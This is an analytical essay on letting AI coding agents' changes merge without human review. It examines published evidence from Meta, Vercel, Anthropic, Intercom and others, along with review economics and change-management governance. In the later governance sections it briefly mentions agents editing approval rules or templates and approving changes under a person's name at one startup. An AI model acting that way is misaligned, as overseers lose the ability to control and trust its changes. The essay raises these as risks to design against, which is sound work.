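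Studies have reached different conclusions about whether agents' code is riskier on average than people's. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed thousands of merged pull requests in popular public projects. The odds that a later change had to fix an agent's work were 1.62 times the odds for a person's work in the same project. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to introduce bugs, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than people's. The studies counted different things and included different agents. The data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ends in July 2025, so it covers agents much less capable than today's.

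Whether a risk model can still separate risky agent changes from safe ones matters more than how risky those changes are on average. A company could set a stricter limit for agents if their changes were all 1.6 times as risky, but no limit would help if the usual warning signs no longer separated good changes from bad.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the closest evidence, and it is discouraging. They compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using four signals that were visible at the time of merging. The two groups looked almost identical, and the only useful signal was the number of commits, or saved steps, in a pull request. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. This makes sense, because many commits suggest that the agent struggled. However, Meta's and Prime Video's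 models use far more signals, and a model that reads the code might find differences that these four don't capture.

Other models have predicted different outcomes for agents' code with some success. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) predicted whether developers would later modify files containing agents' code. A model that used the file's size and recent history had an AUC of 0.78, and one that used the code itself had an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But developers modify code for many reasons, most of them unrelated to harm. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) predicted how much work a pull request would give reviewers. It reached an AUC of 0.96 with simple facts such as file types and the size of the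 change, but a change that is quick to review can still take down a service.

The direct test would be to train a model on people's changes and measure how well it finds agents' changes that cause incidents. *LLMVul* (2026) lists a similar open question, whether security-flaw detectors trained on human-written code also work on code from language models.

Large companies may partly solve the problem by retraining their models. Agents already write much of the code that Meta merges, so a model trained on recent changes would learn from agents' mistakes as well as people's. Adams and colleagues note that agents' changes are hard to separate from people's, because people also use AI to write changes they submit under their own names.

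Smaller companies can't do this so easily. A company that merges 100 agent-made changes a day, with incidents at Meta's rate of about two in a thousand, would have about one incident every five days. The company would need more than 16 months to collect 100 examples, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent that caused them. It could learn faster by also counting reverts and follow-up fixes, which are more common than incidents, but a model trained on those would predict small mistakes along with serious ones.

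## What happened where low-risk changes skipped human review?

Several companies now let low-risk changes skip human review, and those that have published results report faster merging and no rise in failures. At Meta, changes that went through automatic review caused far fewer incidents than other changes. At Vercel, engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that merged without human review. But companies let only their safest changes skip review, and safe changes rarely fail with or without it. A fair test would compare similar changes with and without review, and of the published cases, only Vercel's trial comes close.

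### Meta's RADAR

RADAR has the largest published record. At the time of the study by Adams and colleagues, it had reviewed 535,290 diffs, landed 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. RADAR-reviewed diffs had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of Meta's other diffs.

Adams and colleagues give these ratios without the underlying rates. If Meta's other diffs still cause about two incidents per thousand, as in the 2024 study of its risk models, RADAR's diffs would have caused about 20 incidents in total. A footnote says that experts examined the incidents by hand, and it seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That finding is more useful than the ratios because it deals with what review might have prevented, but it relies on Meta's own experts judging afterwards what a colleague would have noticed.

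The results also combine every source of change that RADAR accepts, from fixed scripts to people's own diffs, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether agent-written diffs did as well as the rest.

RADAR is designed to pick out the safest diffs, so the ratios can't show that skipping review is harmless. Suppose a company makes 1,000 simple changes, two of which would cause an incident without review, and 1,000 complicated ones, 60 of which would. Its reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they look at. If they review only the complicated changes, those cause 30 incidents and the simple ones cause two. The unreviewed changes then have one-fifteenth the incident rate of the reviewed ones, even though skipping review doubled the incidents from simple changes from one to two.

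Selecting safer changes could explain part of the gap by itself. In Meta's 2024 test, before any changes were exempted from review, the half that the best risk model rated safest caused incidents at about one-eighth the rate of the other half. RADAR's other checks could plausibly account for the rest of the gap, in which case we could learn almost nothing about the value of human review from the one-fiftieth figure.

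Adams and colleagues accept most of this. They say that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random and that their comparison is "not a causal estimate". Their abstract still concludes that such automation can reduce review bottlenecks "without compromising production safety", which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports.

The paper calculates both rates over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. People may have landed some of these later, but a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of them landed, and the figures for Meta's other diffs count only landed ones, the true ratios would be about 1.6 times as high but still low, at a little over half for reverts and about one in 31 for incidents.

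The paper also reports that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. This can't be right, since a 100% reduction would mean that diffs closed instantly. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% lower.

Either would be a large saving, but the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower, so much of the saving may have come from steps other than review. RADAR can land a bot's diff automatically, whereas a person who gets approval at 6 p.m. may not land the diff until the next morning. RADAR's diffs are also simpler than average, so they probably need fewer revisions.

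### Vercel's trial

Vercel tried automatic approval on a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and all of them used to need a person's approval. Under that rule, pull requests took 29 hours on average to go from ready for review to merged. More than half of the approvals came without a comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes.

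Before the trial began, Vercel wrote down the conditions for ending it. It would stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks (returns of the live site to an earlier release) a week, or if the team turned against the idea. Both numerical limits were three times the usual level, which for the revert rate was 1.7%.

For about three weeks, the classifier labelled every pull request while engineers improved its prompt, and the approval process stayed the same. Vercel then had its agent post each label with the reasons for it, so that engineers could report mistakes. The agent began approving low-risk pull requests only after that. Engineers could still ask a colleague to review any of them.

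Setting limits beforehand is good practice because it makes a bad result harder to explain away, but these limits were loose. The 5.1% limit would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 changes that skipped review. The 1% safety threshold that Vercel also mentions would have allowed only six.

None of those 671 changes needed a revert. In the comparison group of 513 low-risk changes that a person did review, engineers reverted two, or 0.39%. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is a fair description of the numbers, but they are small. If review had no effect, chance alone would put both reverts in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate of the unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%.

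Vercel did not randomly choose which low-risk changes a person would review. It says that 43% of them received a review that nobody required. The 513 reviewed changes are also 43% of the 1,184 low-risk changes, so they seem to be changes that somebody wanted reviewed. Some teams like reviewing each other's work, but engineers also had more reason to ask for a second opinion when they felt unsure about a change, so the reviewed group may have been slightly riskier to begin with.

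The reviews in that group were also light. Vercel says 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, which leaves about 150 changes on which a reviewer wrote anything. The trial therefore mostly compared no review with reviews that left no comments, so it is weak evidence of what a careful review would have caught. A company whose reviewers read closely might lose more by skipping review.

Vercel argues that compulsory review was already "theater". It may be right about its own reviews, but review can have benefits besides comments. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read a change may check it more carefully before submitting it.

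Sending a random half of the low-risk changes to reviewers would have removed selection bias, but the trial would have needed far more changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, a company needs about 5,800 changes in each group. At 400 pull requests a week, Vercel's repository would take more than six months to fill both groups. Meta's RADAR reviewed more changes than that in a day at its peak.

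Vercel's evidence on speed is stronger. The median time to merge was 0.5 hours for pull requests that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. At the 90th percentile, the gap was 58.3 hours. The average time to merge across the whole repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

The headline figure of 58% of all pull requests merging without human review doesn't fit the trial's other numbers. Only 57% of low-risk changes skipped review, and high-risk changes always need it, so fewer than 57% of all pull requests must have skipped review during the trial. Engineers may have asked for fewer reviews later, or the headline figure may count only low-risk changes.

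Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Vercel traced each one to the pull request that triggered it, and none came from an automatically approved change. The only rollback linked to an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved. This is only one case, but it shows that human approval doesn't guarantee a change is safe.

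Automatic approval might also help by giving reviewers more time for risky changes. At Vercel, the number of pull requests each reviewer handled fell from 13 a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. Reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. That increase may reflect better reviewing, or reviewers may have been prompted to mention security by the warnings Vercel had begun posting on high-risk changes. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with barely a look stayed at about 12%.

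### Anthropic's Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, according to Wang. A classifier decides whether each pull request needs approval from two people, one person or nobody, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

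The classifier is one of many safeguards. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the work that produced it. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each bug is real. A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. The tests then run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's employees use new features before the public gets them.

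Wang also says that the team moved most of the reading to machines and invested heavily in making mistakes easy to undo. The figures compare two periods that differed in many ways, so they can't show what the classifier contributed or what would have happened to the same changes under full human review. The classifier might have increased bad merges while better bug-finding reduced them by more.

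A lower share of reverted changes also doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If merges had doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June. Users notice how often the product breaks, regardless of how many other changes succeed. The share can also fall because agents split the same work into smaller changes.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long changes wait for them. Wang explains that reviewing less saves no time if people then spend it fixing what bad code breaks. Other companies would do well to copy this, since several of the published results include hours saved on merging but omit hours spent on repairs.

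### Smaller companies

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves more than 19% of its pull requests, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. It began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. By the 3/n rule, the true revert rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 pull requests written by Claude went live without human review. Intercom gives no separate revert figure for those.

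Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the code that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the part customers see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures don't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones, so they don't show the effect of skipping human review. Agents also drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

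Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. That would be true however good the reviewers were, because until recently every change needed a person's approval.

One of its examples does show what an automatic reviewer can add. In a test on old pull requests, the agent objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. Intercom's engineers assumed the agent was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A human reviewer would probably have approved the change in seconds, and many lists of pre-approved low-risk changes would have covered it.

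Customer.io, which sells software for sending marketing messages, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests, and its merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes (Bates, *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*). If Customer.io's changes cause incidents about as often as Meta's, at two per thousand, 500 ordinary changes would cause no incidents about 37% of the time. A run of 500 low-risk changes without an incident would therefore be expected with or without review.

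Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the company, which makes software for customer-support teams, began by automatically approving pull requests that changed only tests. This worked, but there were only a handful a week, so reviewers hardly noticed a difference. The company then widened the scope and had two agents from different companies, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, review each pull request separately. Two models may make some of the same mistakes, so the second review probably adds less protection than a fully independent one would.

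### Companies reporting on their own systems

None of these companies reports that skipping review led to more failures. Those that describe their rules in any detail still have people review the riskier changes, and Meta, Vercel and Intercom let an author ask for a human reviewer even when the system would approve the change. The agreement among these companies is some evidence, since they differ in size and in the kind of software they make.

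But nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. Vercel and Anthropic also sell AI tools for developers, so they benefit if other companies trust automatic approval. A company whose trial went badly would have less reason to publish it, and several of these accounts are blog posts that also help the company recruit engineers. I expect the typical result to be somewhat worse than the published ones.

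PyTorch could provide a better check because its pull requests are public. In November 2026, the project launched GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight is an open-source version of RADAR.

When PyTorch described the plan in May, it said RADAR's approvals inside Meta were good but gave no figures. It wanted only to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without relaxing the project's standard for accepting code. It limited the plan to maintainers because the method depends on trusting the author, so a pull request from an outsider's agent would still need human review.

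As of early December 2026, PyTorch did not appear to have published any results from GreenLight. When it does, a low revert rate will be hard to interpret, because maintainers know the code best and probably make fewer mistakes than other contributors. But outside researchers could compare GreenLight's approvals with similar human-approved changes by the same maintainers. Nobody outside Meta can make that comparison for RADAR, because Adams and colleagues did not release data on individual diffs.

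### What reverts miss

These reports most often measure harm by reverts because reverts are easy to count. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change.

Some faults go unnoticed for a long time, and until someone finds them, the change that caused them counts as a success. Vercel doesn't say how long it waited before counting a change as a success, and a change merged on the last day of a trial has had little time to fail.

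Skipping human review could make faults harder to trace. A reviewer who has read a change may remember it when something odd happens a week later. If only an agent has read it, a fault may stay in the code longer, which would make the revert rate look better.

Teams also fix many faults without a revert, for example by writing a small correction or switching off a feature flag. Wang lists both as ways the Claude Code team recovers from mistakes. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, which may partly explain why the studies of public projects disagreed about whether agents' changes are riskier than people's.

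Reverts can also overstate harm because, as Adams and colleagues note, engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution. They add that engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several changes caused an incident. Counting both incidents and reverts, as Meta does, helps, but neither measure detects working code that will be hard to change later.

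Review also teaches engineers how the code works. If agents write and approve a service's code for a year, the engineer called when the service fails may be reading that code for the first time. Adams and colleagues think little of this knowledge is currently lost with RADAR, because the diffs it handles differ from those people usually review. They expect this may change as RADAR covers more.

### What reviewers say they would accept

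Many reviewers are less comfortable with agent-made changes than these companies' policies might suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents imagined a change that had passed its automatic tests and said how likely they were to accept it without asking for more explanation. They did this for eight kinds of change, each written once by a person and once by an AI.

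The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and the share who rated the AI's version lower than the person's.

| Kind of change | Would accept from a person | Would accept from an AI | Rated the AI's version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
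| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrency (code that does several things at once) | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

Two-thirds would accept an AI's documentation change without further explanation, but half of them rated it lower than the same change from a person, even though documentation mistakes usually do little damage.

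The biggest gap was for refactoring. Vercel's classifier treats refactoring as low-risk, and Meta's AI reviewer counts refactoring as a sign of safety if the program's behaviour stays the same. The reviewers in the survey seem to doubt that it does stay the same. An agent may label a change as refactoring, and the tests may pass, even though the program now behaves differently in a case that no test covers. A company that wants its engineers to trust automatic approval might do better to begin with cleanup and tests, and add refactoring later.

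The survey probably exaggerates the gap, because the questions about people's changes always came first and the questions about AI's changes put more emphasis on human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom work on public projects that receive pull requests from strangers. Their experience may differ from that of a Meta engineer who knows which runbook produced a diff.

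In the same survey, 43.9% of reviewers said they would typically block an AI's change if they remained unsure about part of it, compared with 19.4% for a person's change (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Before reading the code in detail, 64.9% trusted an AI's change less than a person's.

Reviewers' decisions may differ from what they say. The same paper cites an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers labeled the revision as written by either a person or an AI, and found that the label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions. More complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

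## Where should the line for automatic approval be drawn?

A company should skip human approval for a change when the review would cost more than the harm it would prevent. That depends on how many bad changes reviewers catch, which few companies have measured. Meta started with a cautious limit and loosened it, but hasn't published figures on how risky the extra changes were. Limiting the risk of each change is also not enough for a company that merges thousands of changes. At 30,000 changes a day, a risk of one incident per 10,000 changes still means three incidents a day.

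### What a review is worth

Take the chance that a change causes harm if nobody reviews it, and subtract the chance that it causes harm after a review. The difference is how much the review lowers the risk. Multiply that by the cost of the harm to get the amount a review saves on average. The company should skip the review if that amount is less than the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay:

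(chance without review − chance with review) × cost of harm < reviewer's time + delay

The table applies this to two changes, with invented figures. In both cases, reviewers catch half of the bad changes.

| | Help-page edit | Removing a database column |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without review | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance of harm with review | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Cost of the harm | $100 | $20 million |
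| Average harm a review prevents | $1 | $500 |
| Reviewer's time and delay | $25 | $100 |
| Ask a person? | No | Yes |

The help-page edit is 400 times as likely to go wrong, but somebody can correct the page in a minute, so a $25 review would save $1.

Whether a change needs approval depends on how likely reviewers are to catch a fault, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose an old payroll report still reads the database column, and reviewers rarely know about such reports. If they catch only one bad removal in 50, a review prevents $20 of harm on average and costs $100. The removal is as dangerous as before, but approval is no longer worth paying for. Rather than let the agent go ahead without protection, the company should spend the money on a safeguard that works, such as keeping the old data for a year. Reviewers would probably have missed the fault in Cloudflare's permission change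 too.

Vercel's automatic classifier costs about five cents per assessment, while ten minutes of an engineer's time might cost $20. A five-cent check is worth running on almost every change, even if it catches far fewer faults than a person would.

Whether low-risk changes are worth reviewing depends heavily on how many harmful ones reviewers catch. In Meta's 2024 test, the half of changes that the best model rated safest caused one incident per 2,600 changes, presumably after colleagues had reviewed them. If reviewers had caught half of the harmful changes, skipping review would add another incident per 2,600 changes, so a $25 review would pay for itself only if an average incident cost more than $65,000. If reviewers had caught only a tenth, an average incident would have to cost more than $585,000.

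The harm from delay varies even more than the cost of a reviewer's time. Fixing a typo can wait until Monday, but customers stay exposed for every hour that a fix for a security hole waits. LinearB's *AI in software development*, which uses the software company's own data on 8.1 million pull requests, reports that agents' pull requests wait 17.6 hours before a review begins, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI.

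### What approval boards catch

The best-known evidence on approval comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on six years of surveys with over 31,000 responses, almost 1,000 of them from 2019. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers" if their organisation required an outside body, such as an advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. DORA also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that degrade the service and need a repair.

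The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against boards than it looks, because DORA ranks teams partly on speed. Two of its four measures are how often teams release and how long a change takes to reach users, and a board that meets every fortnight will slow a team down. The other two are how quickly teams recover from failures and how often their changes fail.

The finding on failures matters more here, but it relies on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and a survey can't easily separate cause from effect. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If the companies with the most outages were the ones that set up boards, and the boards then helped, the survey might show no difference between companies with and without them.

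Other research has found similar results to DORA's. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three DORA researchers, used data from 2014 to 2017 and found "no correlation" between outside approval and the change fail rate, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a separate survey, which found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or failure rates, but that effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability.

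Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes it reviewed in 2019, and that at some firms the board had not rejected any (HSF Kramer (2021) summarises the review). A board that never rejects a change might still improve changes, because teams may fix their plans before the meeting, but the company has little evidence that the board's approvals prevent problems.

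DORA also found that adding approvals slows the process, so teams release larger batches of work less often, and larger batches are more likely to fail. If this is right, approval sometimes increases the risk it is supposed to reduce, and the left side of the formula could be negative.

None of this shows that companies can safely drop review by a colleague, the step that Meta and Vercel skip. In 2019, DORA advised replacing outside approval with review by another team member, supported by automated tests, and it still does in its current guidance on change approval. It also warns against treating all changes equally, since reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need it, and recommends flagging high-risk changes for extra scrutiny.

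DORA's newest publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), puts more weight on automation. It describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking what AI produces, and argues that testing and approval have to scale with the volume of code. It recommends moving from manual checkpoints to automated security and quality gates that nobody can skip, while keeping compulsory security reviews that people do together, partly so that teams stay familiar with their own code.

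The same publication includes a sample cost-benefit calculation, which assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. The extra downtime costs $344,000, according to InfoQ (2026). A company could put its own figures into the calculation to estimate what a small rise in failures would cost.

### What colleagues catch

Before Vercel's trial, its reviewers approved more than half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, so they seem to have caught little. But five minutes can be enough to review a one-line change, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have no reason to comment.

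Another Vercel figure is closer to the one in the formula. Reviewers formally asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is a share of the pull requests that people reviewed, they read about 110 for each one they sent back. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 hours of reading per objection. Preventing an outage would justify that time and renaming a variable would not, but Vercel doesn't say what the objections were about.

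Reviewers may catch more in agents' work than these figures imply. LinearB reports that 32.7% of AI pull requests merge within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those written without AI. Reviewers rejecting bad work might explain part of that gap. But some of the unmerged AI pull requests may never have been reviewed, and people often ask an agent for several attempts and keep one. LinearB's figures also include difficult changes that no company would approve automatically.

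Vercel divides review into alignment (agreeing on what to build) and verification (confirming that it works). It argues that most changes to a mature product need only verification, which AI does well. This argument is reasonable when an engineer has already decided that the change should happen. It is less convincing when an agent finds its own work, because there may be no prior agreement that the work is worth doing. For example, an agent could remove a feature without introducing bugs, even though a few large customers rely on that feature.

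The main objection to figures like Vercel's is that review also makes authors more careful, as Adams and colleagues note. If so, a company can't estimate the risk of unreviewed changes from its past records, because the people who wrote those changes expected someone to review them. An agent presumably doesn't get careless when nobody will review its code, but the engineer who gave it the task might, for example by submitting the result without looking at it.

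Review also spreads knowledge of the code, a benefit that the formula leaves out and that would be hard to price.

A company could keep some of both benefits by sending a random sample of low-risk changes to reviewers. If it merges 1,000 such changes a week and samples one in 20, the reviews would take about eight hours a week. Authors can't tell which changes a colleague will read, and engineers still see some of the code. The sample would also show how many faults reviewers catch, a figure most companies lack.

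### Meta's thresholds

Meta sets its limits for automatic approval by ranking changes on their Diff Risk Score. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its score is among the lowest 5%. The limit is the lowest 20% for agent sources without a strong record and the lowest 50% for proven runbooks. Each organisation within Meta can choose different limits.

The strictest limit applies to people, probably because a proven runbook does one narrow chore that it has done many times before, while a person's change could be almost anything. A change still has to pass the other checks, so fewer than half of a proven runbook's changes might land automatically. Some limits for people must be looser than the default, because 26% of changes passed RADAR's checks for human authors, unless Meta left some ineligible changes out of that figure.

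A limit based on rank fixes the share of changes that qualify but not the risk the company accepts. Suppose agents take on harder work and all their changes become twice as risky. If Meta recalculates the ranking from recent changes, the safest half will still qualify, at twice the risk. A limit based on the formula would admit fewer changes.

Meta also relaxed one threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of changes that could qualify. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and they conclude that the relaxation increased automation "without degrading safety".

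The RADAR paper doesn't give the approval rate before the relaxation, so readers can't tell how much it rose, and it reports no statistical test. Its safety figures are RADAR's overall revert and incident rates, which combine changes from before and after the relaxation. The paper also acknowledges that Meta may have altered other parts of the system at about the same time.

The incident rate is missing for the newly admitted changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Suppose the safest quarter of changes causes one incident per 10,000 and the next quarter causes four. The average of 2.5 looks excellent beside a rate of 20 for all other changes, even though the new changes are four times as risky as the old ones. A company that relaxes a limit should count incidents in the new band separately. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30,000 changes without an incident to be confident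 that the band's rate was no higher than one per 10,000. A company with RADAR's volume could collect them within weeks, but most companies would need years.

### A total risk budget

The formula can give the right answer for every change and still leave a company with too many incidents. Suppose a company makes 30,000 changes a day, about as many as Anthropic merged on its busiest day in September, and one in 10,000 causes an incident costing $50,000. If reviewers would catch half of the harmful changes, each review prevents $2.50 of harm on average. Under the formula, the company would therefore skip every review and have three incidents a day, or about 1,100 a year.

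Reviewing every change at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, which isn't realistic. But the formula assumes that every incident costs the same, however many there are. Customers might forgive one outage a month but leave after three in a day, and a small on-call team can't repair several services at once.

The formula also relies on estimates that can all be wrong at once. A new model may make the same mistake in thousands of changes. If the true incident rate were one in 1,000, the company would have 30 incidents a day, even though each change looked safe when the system approved it.

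The FCA reviewed about a million changes that British financial firms made in 2019. Fewer than 2% caused an incident, but that still came to 13,767 incidents, according to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. Agents quickly increase the number of changes. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company responded by reviewing its controls, including testing and its capacity to roll changes back (InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026)). At the same risk per change, Spotify's incidents would also more than double.

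A total risk budget limits the combined harm expected from all automatically approved changes over a period, such as a week. For example, a company might allow itself one expected incident a week. Each change uses up part of the budget according to its predicted risk, and once the budget runs out, further changes go to a person until the next period.

| Kind of change | Changes a week | Chance of an incident, each | Expected incidents a week |
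|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Tidying code | 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Dependency updates | 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Total | 24,400 | | 1.0 |

Dependency updates are less than 2% of the changes but use 40% of the budget. To approve twice as many of them, the company would have to make them safer, perhaps by releasing them in stages, or send all of the tidying to reviewers. With only a limit on each change, it would never face that choice. A budget also reduces what an agent can gain by splitting a large change into small ones.

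A company could also set the budget in money instead of incidents, so that worse failures use up more of it. The company would still need a separate ban on automatic approval for changes that could ruin it.

Existing systems limit some totals but not others. Vercel's limit of 7.2 rollbacks a week stays the same however many changes the company merges. Its 5.1% limit on reverts is a rate, so twice as many changes could produce twice as many reverts without breaching it. Meta's daily caps limit what each runbook can do, but the combined total grows whenever Meta admits another runbook.

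Since the predictions may be wrong, the company also has to compare the budget with the incidents that actually happen, without reacting to every bad week. If the true average is one incident a week, chance alone would produce two or more in about one week in four. Four or more would happen in only about one week in 50, so four in a week would be a reasonable point to stop automatic approval and find out what has changed.

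## Who defines the classes and keeps them up to date?

In organisations with formal change management, a central authority sets the criteria for each class, and the teams that run the services propose new classes. Meta lets each part of the company choose many of its own limits for automatic approval, while Vercel's head of governance helped write a single framework. Most published policies explain how to create a class in more detail than how to withdraw one. Several accept a new class after one to five successful runs, which is very little evidence for a change that an agent may make thousands of times. The rules also give little protection if agents can edit them or approve changes under a person's name, as agents did at one startup in 2026.

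### Roles at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revised its change management rules in May and June 2026. Its *Change Management Policy* (2026) sets the requirements, and its *Change Management Process* (2026) assigns the work.

| Role | Part in the life of a change class |
|---|---|
| Process owner | Answers for the policy and approves changes to the process itself |
| Programme management office | Writes and enforces the policy, trains staff and monitors results |
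| Change authority | Defines the criteria for each class and the level of authorisation it needs |
| Change advisory board | Reviews normal and high-risk changes and makes recommendations |
| Change approver | Authorises or rejects individual requests |
| Change analysts | Submit changes and carry them out |
| Audit and quality assurance | Check the records independently |

The IRS requires different "individuals or roles" to start, assess, authorise, carry out and validate a change, and nobody may control a request from beginning to end. A company could technically comply by giving two agents different roles. But if both agents run the same model and take instructions from the same person, the second adds much less protection than a second person would.

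A standard change at the IRS needs no further authorisation, but a frontline manager still confirms that each request is complete and meets a business need, and a coordinator checks that it is in the right class. The change then skips the design, testing and technical review stages. This works for a few requests a day, but if an agent made 500 standard changes a day, a manager would have to confirm all 500 and would probably stop reading them.

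### From proposal to approval

Under Stanford University IT's *Completing Standard Change Template Proposal*, a team that wants a new class of standard change explains why, gives examples of similar changes that were low-risk and successful, and fills in the template that later requests will use. The team then presents the proposal to the advisory board, which decides whether to approve it.

The template fixes the description and the risk assessment, and only one group of staff may use it, but anyone who uses it can edit the change plan. An agent could therefore write new steps into an approved template, and the request would still have the low risk rating that the board gave to the old steps. For agents, the template should also lock the steps and leave only the blanks editable, such as the server name.

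Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* calls standard changes "routine" and allows a person, a program or both to carry them out. The team answers six questions about the procedure, such as how many users a failure would affect and whether staff can test and undo the change. The highest score on any one question sets the overall risk. The owner of the system approves the procedure, and the university recommends that moderate-risk procedures also go to the advisory board. The document should list who may use the procedure, and that list could name particular AI agents.

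According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ*, a team can't edit a proposal after submitting it, and only a member of the board that approves changes can. This restriction matters more when an agent drafts the proposal, because the agent could otherwise rewrite the text between review and decision.

EGI, a European federation that provides computing for research, requires a new kind of change to go through the normal route first. The service owner can then nominate it as a standard change. If the board agrees, the owner adds it to a list for that service, with a link to the original request. Anyone planning a change can check the list, and an investigator can later see what the board approved.

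### How much evidence a new class needs

Organisations require few successful runs before they class a change as standard. Miami University's *Request a "Change" Become a "Standard Change"* requires one, plus documents showing that the change is repeatable and low-risk. The University of Texas requires three in a row, and Stanford's list of change types requires at least three to five with no issues.

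The 3/n rule doesn't work for so few runs, since after one success it gives a limit of 300%. The table therefore gives the exact limit, the failure rate at which that many successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For hundreds of runs or more, the two limits are nearly the same.

| Successful runs, no failures | Who accepts or reports this many | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
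| 1 | Miami University | 95% |
| 3 | University of Texas, Stanford's minimum | 63% |
| 5 | Top of Stanford's range | 45% |
| 671 | Vercel's trial | 0.45%, or 1 in 224 |
| 3,000 | | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | | 1 in 10,000 |

A procedure that fails half the time will still succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. Three successful runs are therefore very weak statistical evidence, but they can be enough for an ordinary standard change because the board has other evidence. Its members can read the steps and see why they should work, and they usually know what to do if the steps fail. The runs mainly confirm that the written procedure is complete.

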